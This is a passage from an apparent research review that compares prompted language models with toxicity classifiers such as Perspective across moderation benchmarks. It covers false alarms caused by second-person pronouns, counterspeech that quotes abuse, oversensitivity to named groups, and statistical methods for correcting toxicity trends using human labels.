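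The texts were replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply's toxicity from 1 (strongly toxic) to 5 (not toxic), and had also rated its bias and how well it suited the customer. Janusko and colleagues trained on 9,615 replies and tested on 1,941, using the rounded average of the three people's ratings as the correct answer. They trained a separate soft prompt for each kind of rating on each of four open models, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement.

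Soft prompts improved agreement over a short written rubric in all 12 cases. For toxicity, the smallest Qwen model's alpha rose from −0.754 with the rubric to 0.735 with a soft prompt. An alpha that far below zero means the model was systematically wrong. With the rubric, the Qwen models gave nearly every reply a 1 or 2, although most of the human ratings were 4 or 5. The larger Llama had partly reversed the scale, and flipping its answers raised its alpha from −0.539 to 0.391.

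Much of the improvement therefore probably came from using the scale correctly, and clearer instructions could achieve a lot of this too. With the longer guidelines that the human raters had received, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.757 on toxicity without any training, up from −0.398 with the short rubric. Soft prompts did better still, so they must have added something beyond the guidelines, but for this model they improved on the guidelines by far less than they improved on the short rubric.

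The tuned nine-billion-parameter Qwen also beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three kinds of rating. This result is less impressive because the GPT models had only the short rubric. The comparison also used the better of two versions of each soft prompt, chosen by their results on the test set, which slightly inflates Qwen's scores. A fairer comparison would give the GPT models the full guidelines and choose the soft prompts on separate data.

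Janusko and colleagues ran two checks. First, they added untrained random vectors. These sometimes improved the worst models, apparently by disrupting their tendency to give the same few scores, but trained vectors did better in nearly every case. Second, they removed the written rubric and left only the soft prompt. The larger Qwen model did slightly better without the rubric, so its 32 vectors contained enough information to do the task, but the larger Llama's alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. In this second test the program forced a choice among the five scores, which may explain Qwen's small gain.

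A soft prompt is trained to match the raters' scores, so the objection about learning their habits applies directly. To test whether the toxicity prompts captured anything more general than those habits, Janusko and colleagues tried them on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about different groups of people. All four models improved. The larger Qwen reached an alpha of 0.619 and came within one point of the human score on 78% of texts, while the larger Llama reached an alpha of 0.410.

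Some knowledge of toxicity may well have carried over from shopping chatbots to statements about minorities. But three of the four untrained models had negative alphas on ToxiGen too, and a soft prompt that only taught them which end of the scale meant "toxic" would also have raised their scores. The untrained models again had only the short rubric, and giving them the longer guidelines would show how much of the improvement came from using the scale correctly and how much from recognising toxic text.

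## Language models and toxicity classifiers on the same texts

Website operators choosing between a toxicity classifier and a prompted language model need results for both on the same texts, scored against the same human labels. Several teams have run such tests since 2022. The language model has usually scored higher, but its lead ranges from negligible to enormous, and the largest leads come from tests on which the toxicity classifier Perspective had little chance of doing well.

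### Early comparisons

One of those tests is SASS, a benchmark from December 2022. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) used it to compare Perspective with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. SASS contains 250 texts of one or two sentences. Eight of its ten categories, such as blackmail, classism and sexual harassment, are for toxic texts with few rude words. The other two are for neutral sentences and harmless texts that tend to cause false alarms. The three researchers labelled the texts themselves, assuming that each had a malicious writer, an unfavourable context and a reader who might leave the discussion.

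A Perspective score above 0.5 counted as toxic. GPT-3 had to answer true or false, with up to two worked examples in the prompt.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3, one example | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3, two examples | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The gap is weak evidence of how Perspective performs in ordinary use. In each toxic category, the researchers produced 15 of the 25 texts by trying out ideas on Perspective and keeping those that scored below 0.5, so Perspective was bound to miss more than half of the toxic texts. GPT-3's 0.61 isn't impressive either, because the researchers had labelled 72% of the texts toxic and a program that flagged everything would have reached 0.84. SASS does show the kind of text Perspective overlooks. For example, Perspective gave "We don't admit people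 from your race in this forum" a score of only 0.36.

Piedras and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 random tweets from a hate speech dataset that was not designed to fool Perspective. GPT-3's lead almost disappeared, with an F1 of 0.52 against Perspective's 0.48.

*OffensEval 2023* (Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) compared six newer language models with the best systems from OffensEval, a competition held in 2019 and 2020. The language models were all open and had at most about seven billion parameters. The competition's raters called a tweet offensive if it contained an insult, a threat or any swearing, even swearing aimed at nobody. The prompt gave the models a similar definition and asked for a one-word answer. The table shows macro-F1 on the English test tweets, 28% of which were offensive in each year.

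| System | 2019 tweets | 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained system | 0.829 | 0.920 |
| Third-best trained system | 0.814 | 0.918 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.793 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 | 0.715 | 0.874 |
| Falcon | 0.648 | 0.734 |
| MPT | 0.547 | 0.736 |
| T0 | 0.430 | 0.397 |
| RedPajama | 0.267 | 0.375 |
| A program that flags nothing | 0.419 | 0.419 |

The winning teams had trained their systems on tweets collected for the competition, while the language models had only the prompt. Flan-T5 still scored close to the winners, but T0 did about as well as a program that flags nothing, and RedPajama did worse. Perspective came 12th in the 2019 competition, so its score was 0.80 or lower, and Flan-T5 may have roughly matched it.

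Newer models don't always do better on this test. The untrained Qwen3 model in Edman and colleagues' 2026 study scored only 0.81 on the 2020 competition's task, though its prompt contained no definition.

### Newer comparisons

The most convincing evidence of a language model outperforming Perspective comes from German news comments. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on 1,592 reader comments. Raters, including professional moderators, had labelled 329 of these as hate speech under a broad definition that also covered insults and vulgar language. GPT-4o was given the definition and told to answer only yes or no, in some runs after seeing one or four labelled examples. Perspective flagged a comment if any of its six scores passed the threshold, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged it if any of eleven categories applied. The fourth system was a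 BERT model that some of the same researchers had earlier trained on comments from the same collection.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Trained BERT | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
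| Perspective, threshold 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o without examples had higher precision and higher recall than Perspective at a threshold of 0.38, so its higher recall didn't come only from flagging more comments. At a threshold of 0.8, the default in the Coral Project's plugin, Perspective caught 6 of the 329 hateful comments. The BERT model caught the most hateful comments but also flagged 577 that weren't hateful, because its developers had chosen a threshold that favours recall.

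The last column is less trustworthy. Weber and colleagues suspected errors in the labels, so they had three people recheck 313 comments on which GPT-4o and the original label disagreed, without telling them GPT-4o's answer. This changed 201 labels. But nobody rechecked the comments on which GPT-4o and the label agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained, and the new labels favour GPT-4o, as the researchers acknowledge. Perspective's F1 at 0.38 also rose, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

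Perspective did worse still at detecting toxicity that only young people perceived. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to label messages and posts that adults had judged harmless. With a threshold of 0.7, Perspective reached an accuracy of 0.440. The study's other figures imply that the young raters called about 57% of the test texts toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored 0.43. Perspective probably flagged very little, which is understandable because its own raters were presumably adults, and adults had judged all of these texts harmless.

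The language models found the task hard too. Asked directly, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.610 and the Chinese model GLM-4 reached 0.635. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model scored between 0.495 and 0.566, no better than flagging everything. GPT-4o tended to miss short, indirect criticism, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not". Adding the young person's age and gender, and details about the text such as who had sent it, raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 0.68. After training on the young people's labels, GLM-4 reached 0.732, while the best of the smaller BERT-type models reached only 0.613.

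#### The HateBench re-run

HateBench, first published in 2025, tests whether classifiers recognise hate speech written by language models. It contains about 7,800 human-labelled, machine-written texts about groups defined by characteristics such as religion, race and gender. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran the test with updated classifiers. They also asked GPT-5-mini to label each text as hateful, not hateful or not applicable (for refusals).

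| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.865 |
| TweetHate | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| OpenAI moderation (newer version) | 0.823 | 0.854 | 0.838 |
| Perspective | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Detoxify (unbiased version) | 0.727 | 0.917 | 0.811 |

GPT-5-mini led TweetHate, an open classifier, by only 0.02. The test favoured the classifiers, because Becker and colleagues gave each one the threshold that maximised its F1 on these texts, while GPT-5-mini had no threshold to adjust. But TweetHate scored 0.864 in the original HateBench study, which would make the result a tie.

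The small lead may not hold on human-written comments. On those from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, TweetHate's F1 fell to 0.663, Detoxify's to 0.593 and Perspective's to 0.484. Becker and colleagues report no score for GPT-5-mini on these comments. Even among the machine-written texts, Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.933 on those by GPT-3.5 to 0.593 on those by OPT, an older open model from Meta.

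The team also had nine models write new texts and used GPT-5-mini's answers as the correct labels. OpenAI's moderation service came first on every measure, probably because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini, as Becker and colleagues point out. When they checked 900 of GPT-5-mini's labels by hand, they disagreed with 12.4%.

In the broadest 2026 comparison on human-written texts, HIPPO, the small language model that Edman and colleagues trained on 36 datasets, beat GPT-5 mini by an average of 15 points, though GPT-5 mini was given no definitions. Together with the HateBench result, this suggests that a small general model can match a ready-made classifier without task-specific training, but that training on a dataset's own labels still greatly improves performance on that dataset.

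### Performance across languages

Flan-T5 did well in English but not in the other languages tested. It was the only one of the six models that Zampieri and colleagues could test on OffensEval's Arabic, Greek and Turkish tweets. Its macro-F1 scores were 0.53, 0.53 and 0.45 respectively, compared with 0.90, 0.85 and 0.83 for the best trained systems. A system that flagged nothing would have scored 0.44 on the Turkish tweets.

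*RTP-LX*, by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, reports a much larger test in 28 languages. To build the dataset of the same name, the team had professional translators adapt 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to each culture. For most languages, they also collected 50 to 100 prompts on local sensitivities, such as the monarchy in Thailand. Three raters per language scored overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and seven specific harms from 1 to 3. In May 2024, ten language models scored the same texts using the raters' instructions with added examples. The team had already run Microsoft's Azure Content Safety service, a commercial classifier that covers four of the harms. They didn't include Perspective, and testing it would have been unfair because its scores had helped to select the prompts.

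Azure's service most often gave exactly the same score as the raters, followed by Llama Guard, with Gemma 7B and GPT-4 Turbo close behind. When de Wynter and colleagues instead used weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, GPT-4 Turbo came first and Llama Guard second to last. Llama Guard may have matched the raters so often partly by repeating the most common score.

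Even GPT-4 Turbo's kappa was on average 0.22 below the human raters' 0.62. The models recognised violence, insults and sexual content fairly well, but agreed poorly with the raters on microaggressions and overall toxicity. One likely reason is that they tended to use the two ends of the three-point scale and skip the middle, where a subtle slight might belong. Agreement was also up to about 10% lower in the languages with the least online text. The exact figures are probably out of date, since these are 2024 models and other studies have tested newer Llama and GPT models.

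In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) labelled 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Bosnian and Croatian, about half of them toxic. Four language models had to answer 0 or 1 for each comment, first given only the comment and then also a short description of the video. The study tested only language models, so it can't show whether a classifier would have done better.

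| Model | F1, comment only | F1 with description | False alarm rate, comment only | False alarm rate with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.714 | 0.819 | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.719 | 0.797 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.723 | 0.794 | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.665 | 0.738 | 3.8% | 7.5% |

Adding the description raised recall by about 12 percentage points on average. The writer of one Serbian comment asked why people had elected a sick person. Every model classified the comment as harmless until it was given the description, which showed that the comment was about a politician who had struggled through an interview. The two raters knew the videos, so models given only the comment had less information than the raters they were scored against. The Civil Comments raters saw no context, so giving a model the parent comment could lower its score even if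 its judgement improved.

### Why the rankings change

Whether a flag counts as an error depends on the dataset's definition of offensiveness or hate speech. Perspective flagged all 18 SASS texts that contained harmless swearing, and all 18 counted as false alarms. On OffensEval, flagging such texts would have been correct, because raters labelled even untargeted swearing as offensive. In hate speech datasets, flagging ordinary insults counts as an error, although Perspective is meant to catch them. A language model can be given the dataset's definition in its prompt, as GPT-4o was in the German test, while Perspective always applies its own.

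Thresholds also affect the two kinds of system unequally. The Chinese study used one standard threshold for Perspective, which can make a classifier look worse than it is. The HateBench re-run tuned every classifier's threshold on the test labels, which makes classifiers look better than they would on new texts. With the new thresholds, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. Becker and colleagues found no such problem in the original study's results and attribute it to the new thresholds.

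The German results show that the share of offensive texts can change how the systems rank, even when each system's rates of hits and false alarms stay the same. The next table gives each system's F1 for three mixes of comments, calculated from its original rates. The 7.6% mix matches the share of toxic comments in the Civil Comments threads that Yue and Vance rebuilt.

| System | 7.6% hateful | 20.7% hateful (actual test) | 50% hateful |
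|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Trained BERT | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

BERT practically ties with GPT-4o when half the comments are hateful, but it comes last when hate speech is rare because it flags 46% of harmless comments. Perspective moves from last place to second as hate speech becomes rarer. A ranking by F1 on a balanced dataset may therefore be wrong for a real comment section. These results don't show which system is best for a particular site, since the site could retune the thresholds for its own mix of comments.

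A system has an advantage on texts it was trained on and on similar texts. In an earlier OpenAI study that Weber and colleagues cite, OpenAI's moderation tool beat Perspective on every dataset except the one from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. Language models may have been trained on public test sets, including their labels. Zampieri and colleagues could not rule this out for OffensEval, because developers disclose so little about their training data. If it happened, Flan-T5's close finish would partly reflect memorization. The German result is less likely to have this problem because its labels appeared in 2024, probably too late for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to have been trained on them.

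### Cost, speed and repeatability

Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service are free, and a site that downloads Detoxify pays only for the computer that runs it. Commercial language models charge for each word fragment they read and write. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic recorded what they paid for 4,500 comments at 2025 prices. Scaled up to a million comments, the costs are:

| Model | Comment only | With description of the video |
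|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $78 | $103 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $186 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1 | $296 | $394 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $2,888 | $3,668 |

Paying more didn't lead to better judgements here, since Claude 3 Opus had the lowest F1 both with and without the description. The cost figures are for one-digit answers, so a model that explains its reasoning would cost more. Becker and colleagues spent $15 in total on labelling roughly 24,000 texts with GPT-5-mini and generating texts with OpenAI's models, so the labelling cost at most about $620 per million texts.

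A small news site could easily afford this, but a large platform might not be able to. At GPT-4.1's price, the 500 million requests a day that Perspective handled in 2021 would have cost about $148,000 a day. A platform can reduce the cost by running a small classifier first, as OpenAI does in some areas. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic similarly suggest adding context only where a case is ambiguous or especially important.

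The speed figures come from separate tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Perspective usually returned a score in about a tenth of a second, while Gemma 4 took about a second per post in Majumdar and colleagues' test on Bluesky. But a low request limit can make even a fast service slow for a researcher. Becker and colleagues sent Perspective at most 60 requests a minute, close to its free quota. At that rate, a million comments would take more than 11 days.

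Classifiers also give more repeatable answers, at least in the short term. Weber and colleagues ran each system three times on the same German comments. Perspective's counts at a threshold of 0.8 were identical in all three runs. GPT-4o with four examples flagged 450 comments in the first run and 445 in the other two, and OpenAI's moderation service varied by one or two. These differences are too small to affect the ranking. The team left GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, at the default of 1.0. Preliminary tests at 0 were no more consistent.

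The results changed much more when the team repeated the whole experiment after relabelling. GPT-4o with four examples flagged 655 comments in its first run, up from 450, although the test set had lost only one comment. New labels can't change how many comments a system flags, so something about the model, the prompt or the settings must have differed. Perspective's published precision and recall at a threshold of 0.38 imply that its count also changed, from 341 flagged comments to 291. Three identical runs therefore don't guarantee the same result later. Anyone with a copy of the BERT model can avoid this problem by running the same version again on the same hardware. Nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective part of these comparisons once Perspective closes.

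## False alarms: harmless text judged offensive

In a sample of 60,668 news comments, Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 65% of the comments that raters had called toxic and 19% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 75% of the toxic comments and 23% of the harmless ones. Because only 7.5% of the comments were toxic, about four in five flags from either model were false alarms. Both models flagged harmless comments much more often when they contained the word "you".

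### The effect of "you"

Yue and Vance counted second-person words, such as "you", "your" and "yourself", in 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. The table shows the share of harmless comments that each system flagged. Detoxify's threshold was set so that it flagged as many comments overall as the raters did. For the Claude models, the flagged comments were those the models classified as toxic.

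| Who or what judged the comment | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Single rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Haiku's false alarm rate rose with the number of "you"s even among comments of similar length, so the rise wasn't only due to long comments having more "you"s and more room to offend. The rate also rose, from 8.3% to 42.9%, among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive. This stricter standard helps exclude rude comments that the raters' label could hide, since a comment normally counts as harmless even if just under half of its raters called it toxic.

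Older models made similar mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo called the comment "Yes you are." toxic, according to *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). About half of GPT-4o's false alarms in that study contained no offensive words, so such words can't explain all of them. Among the eleven language models studied, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms than smaller ones from the same family.

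Even large language models are more likely to flag a harmless comment if it uses "you" often. Yue and Vance tested seven language models on the 5% sample, making each flag about as many comments as the raters did. Even then, a harmless comment with at least four second-person words was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as one with none, depending on the model. Among the seven toxicity classifiers, the ratio was 3.2 for Detoxify and at most 2.4 for the others.

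Haiku also flagged harmless comments on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages more often when they contained "you". The difference was 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points when the prompt asked each forum's own question, such as whether a comment was a personal attack. Haiku did not show this bias in conversations with chatbots, where people address the other party most of the time.

### From false alarms to a false trend

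This error affects research as well as moderation, because researchers use automatic labels to study whether discussions become more toxic as they go on. One way to measure how far a discussion has gone is reply depth, which is 0 for the comment that starts a thread, 1 for a reply to it, and 2 for a reply to that reply. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 according to Haiku's, so Haiku's labels overstate the change by 1.05 points per level.

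Haiku's false rise with thread depth occurs because people address each other more often deep in a thread. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the rise disappeared.

In random samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, a researcher using Haiku's labels would reach a different conclusion about the trend than one using the raters' labels in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on sample size. For 74 pairs of news sites, the raters' labels clearly showed which site had more toxic comments. Haiku's labels reversed the order for 16 of those pairs.

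#### Does the word itself cause the flags?

Comments that address someone may also contain more questions or disagreement, and Haiku might be reacting to those. Yue and Vance therefore changed only the pronouns in each comment. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

They applied this rule to all 24,116 comments in the 5% sample that contained a second-person word and had Haiku judge the original and rewritten versions. The false rise fell by 67% for Haiku, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level, and by 73% for Sonnet. Replacing one second-person word lowered Haiku's flag rate on harmless comments by 4.8 points, and replacing three lowered it by 13 points. Conversely, changing "they" to "you" in clearly harmless replies at least two levels down raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

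This is strong evidence that the pronoun causes many of the flags, but some of those flags may be reasonable. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" only in its original form. No rater called the comment toxic, though it looks like an insult. With "they", it no longer targets the person in the discussion, who then has less reason to leave, so a judge applying Perspective's definition of toxicity could fairly treat the two versions differently. No human rated the rewritten comments. The rewrite also lowered the share of toxic comments that Haiku caught, from 65% to 61%. Still, it's hard to defend flagging half of the harmless comments with four or more second-person words when a single rater flags a tenth of them.

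#### Context and better instructions did not help

Showing the models the parent comment increased Haiku's false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level and barely changed Sonnet's, even though the parent comment gives a model a better chance of recognising "you" as an ordinary part of a reply. Raters who saw the parent comment reported no rise. When the models saw both comments, rewriting the pronouns in both removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise and 48% of Sonnet's among replies where either comment addressed someone, so the models must also be reacting to something else about the exchange.

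Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the false rise by 0.26 points per level, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the address. Letting the model reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83. Adding eight worked examples slightly improved Haiku's agreement with the raters, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but increased the false rise by 0.29, so choosing the prompt with the best agreement would have meant accepting a larger false rise.

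### Why good agreement can hide the error

Kappa counts errors without regard to where they occur, but a trend depends on where they occur. Yue and Vance prove that the gap between a judge's trend and the raters' trend is always the sum of three parts:

1. **Evenly spread errors.** If the judge makes the same share of errors at every depth, it shrinks the real trend towards zero. It cannot reverse the trend as long as it flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones.
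2. **Uneven false alarms.** If the judge flags more harmless comments at greater depth, it adds a rise that isn't there.
3. **Uneven hits.** If the judge catches a larger share of toxic comments at greater depth, that also adds a rise.

About 90% of Haiku's false rise comes from uneven false alarms and 6% from evenly spread errors.

A small example from the paper shows how an apparently good judge can produce a false trend. Suppose each depth from 0 to 6 has the same number of comments, and 10% of the comments at each depth are toxic. The judge catches 80% of the toxic comments at every depth, but the share of harmless comments it wrongly flags rises by one percentage point per depth, from 5% at depth 0 to 11% at depth 6.

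| | Depth 0 | Depth 6 | All depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4.5% | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 17.9% | 15.2% |

The flag rate rises by 5.4 points over six levels, or 0.9 points per level, although the real rate of toxicity stays the same. The judge agrees with the raters on 90.8% of comments. Chance agreement is 0.152 × 0.10 + 0.848 × 0.90 = 0.778, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.778)/(1 − 0.778), or 0.58 when calculated from unrounded values. A single human rater on Civil Comments has a kappa of only 0.43, so most researchers would probably accept this judge.

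Even a kappa of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a judge's trend will match the raters' trend. On the news comments, the trend for a judge with that kappa and the same flag rate as the raters could be anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Those are the mathematical extremes, but among real models, too, the one with the best agreement doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. In the next table, all seven models flag about as many comments as the raters do. The last column gives the judge's trend minus the raters' trend, in points per level.

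| Model | Kappa | Error in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.26 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | +0.19 |

Gemma's error is small enough to be due to chance. Sonnet's judgments agree best with the raters' but distort the trend most. Across all the language models and classifiers Yue and Vance compared, higher agreement with the raters, measured by kappa, usually went with a smaller error. But a researcher can't use kappa to determine whether a particular trend is real.

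The standard statistical correction fails here too. It divides the judge's trend by the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which for Haiku is about 0.65 − 0.19 = 0.46. This corrects for evenly spread errors, which shrink the trend. Haiku's main problem is uneven errors, so the correction enlarges its false trend from +0.93 to +2.02.

### Correcting the trend with human labels

A more reliable remedy is to have people label some of the comments and use their labels to correct the model's count. In an invented example, a model predicts that 2,000 of 10,000 deep replies are toxic. People label a random 500 of the 10,000 and find 40 toxic replies, where the model had predicted 100. Each labelled reply stands for 20 replies, so the overcount of 60 becomes 1,200, and the corrected total is 800. Repeating this at each depth gives a corrected trend.

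Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, uses the same idea but chooses the comments more carefully. It starts with a small set of human labels and fits a model that predicts the rest from the language model's answers, other classifiers' scores and each comment's place in the discussion. It then selects more comments for human labelling in four rounds, favouring those that strongly affect the trend and have labels that are hard to predict. Each correction is weighted by the inverse of the comment's chance of selection, so a comment with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. On average, the corrections cancel the prediction errors, so a poor language model widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate.

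Yue and Vance tested this on comments that already had human labels, revealing only the labels the method required. The 95% intervals contained the raters' true figure about 95% of the time, as they should. On the news comments, the typical margin of error for the trend was 1.34 points per level with 250 human labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are therefore usually enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the raters' slight fall of 0.12 from no change.

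This is a good solution for a researcher who needs one overall figure, but it doesn't help the person whose harmless comment was removed, because the corrected trend doesn't show which of Haiku's flags were wrong. The trend also reflects what the raters considered toxic without seeing the parent comment.

### Counterspeech that quotes abuse

Suppose somebody objects to the comment from earlier sections by writing, "Don't say 'surprisingly well argued, for a woman'. It's insulting." The reply contains the offensive words but doesn't use them to demean anyone. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. Systems that don't distinguish the two can remove counterspeech (replies that challenge abuse).

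Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using hateful statements paired with experts' replies countering them.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly called hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |

The differences are uncertain because the percentages imply only about 90 replies. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 29% of the replies with quotation marks and 7% of the others, but the 29% seems to be just two replies out of seven.

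There is better evidence that confusion between use and mention causes these errors. Gligorić and colleagues separately asked GPT-4 whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. The test included replies to misinformation as well as to hate. GPT-4 wrongly called 15.8% of the replies harmful when it mistook a mention for a use, compared with 4.5% when it recognised the mention.

GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms when the prompt defined use and mention, gave examples of both and told the model to reason step by step. Its false alarm rate on replies to hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. This prompt may have worked because, unlike the instruction about "you", it gave the model a procedure for telling the two cases apart. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that it could also help people disguise abuse as a quotation.

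Melis and colleagues tested small open models on HateCheck's examples of people quoting hate speech to condemn it. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 94% of them, Flan-T5 85% and a Mistral model 77%. Llama 3 flagged only 8% of neutral sentences that named a group, so group names alone don't explain its errors.

Newer models have improved a lot. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026, and all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts left alone. But one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 quotations (16%). HateCheck has also been public for years, so the models may have seen its sentences in training and could do worse on new counterspeech.

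### Oversensitivity to named groups

Perspective gives harmless sentences higher toxicity scores when they mention gay people, and some language models make a similar mistake. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, found that Llama 2 7B and Mixtral tended to flag too many texts from two collections of veiled hate speech. The wrongly flagged texts included the news item "vandals target black women Maryland home". GPT-3.5, if anything, flagged slightly too few.

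Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to texts that mention both a vulnerable group and a sensitive topic, such as vandalism. The two models did much better on ToxiGen, where a typical harmless text might describe Muslim migration in the 19th century without mentioning violence. This explanation is plausible, but the collections differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test the effect of changing only the group's name.

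Wang and Song ran that test on the newer models. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. On the 96 harmless templates, the differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared. The differences in the full HateCheck collection came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which it includes for only some of the groups. A moderator who measured false alarms by group on the full collection could therefore attribute errors to a group's name when reclaimed slurs caused them.

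Changing the group named in a statement had a larger effect on misses. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models often interpreted a remark about "women like you" as dislike of one person, but recognised the same wording about trans people as an attack on a group. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the difference.

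Swapping the names can't reveal oversensitivity that is equal across all seven groups. Comparing models with human raters is better for that, and newer models seem readier than people to call comments hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol also compared their nine models with the raters of the Measuring Hate Speech comments, and all nine called comments hateful more readily than the median rater. Across 33 models, the more capable ones generally had a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and threshold.

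Even after accounting for how hateful human raters found each comment, all nine models were more likely to judge a comment hateful if it was about Muslims, and generally less likely if it was about gay people. Current models therefore do not overreact to every minority, and a single threshold for all groups would not correct both errors.

GPT-5-mini also made more false alarms than misses. In the HateBench test, Becker and colleagues found that it called 748 texts hateful that human raters had not, and missed 270 hateful ones. Those texts were machine-written, so this doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag ordinary comments.

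### What unreliable judges are still good for

A language model that labels individual comments badly may still identify the better of two classifiers. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, tested this with three small open models and three datasets: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and a Spanish collection called DETESTS. The models had to answer "True" or "False" without a definition of hate speech.

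On the HateXplain dataset, Mistral's Nemo model missed only 620 hateful posts but wrongly flagged 7,175 others, about half of the posts that weren't hateful. Some of these false alarms are understandable because Piot and colleagues counted posts that HateXplain labels merely "offensive" as not hateful, and the prompt didn't explain the difference.

They then created simulated classifiers by randomly flipping a growing share of the human labels. They ranked these classifiers by F1 twice, once against the human labels and once against a model's labels. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Each cell in the table gives the model's kappa with the human majority, followed by tau.

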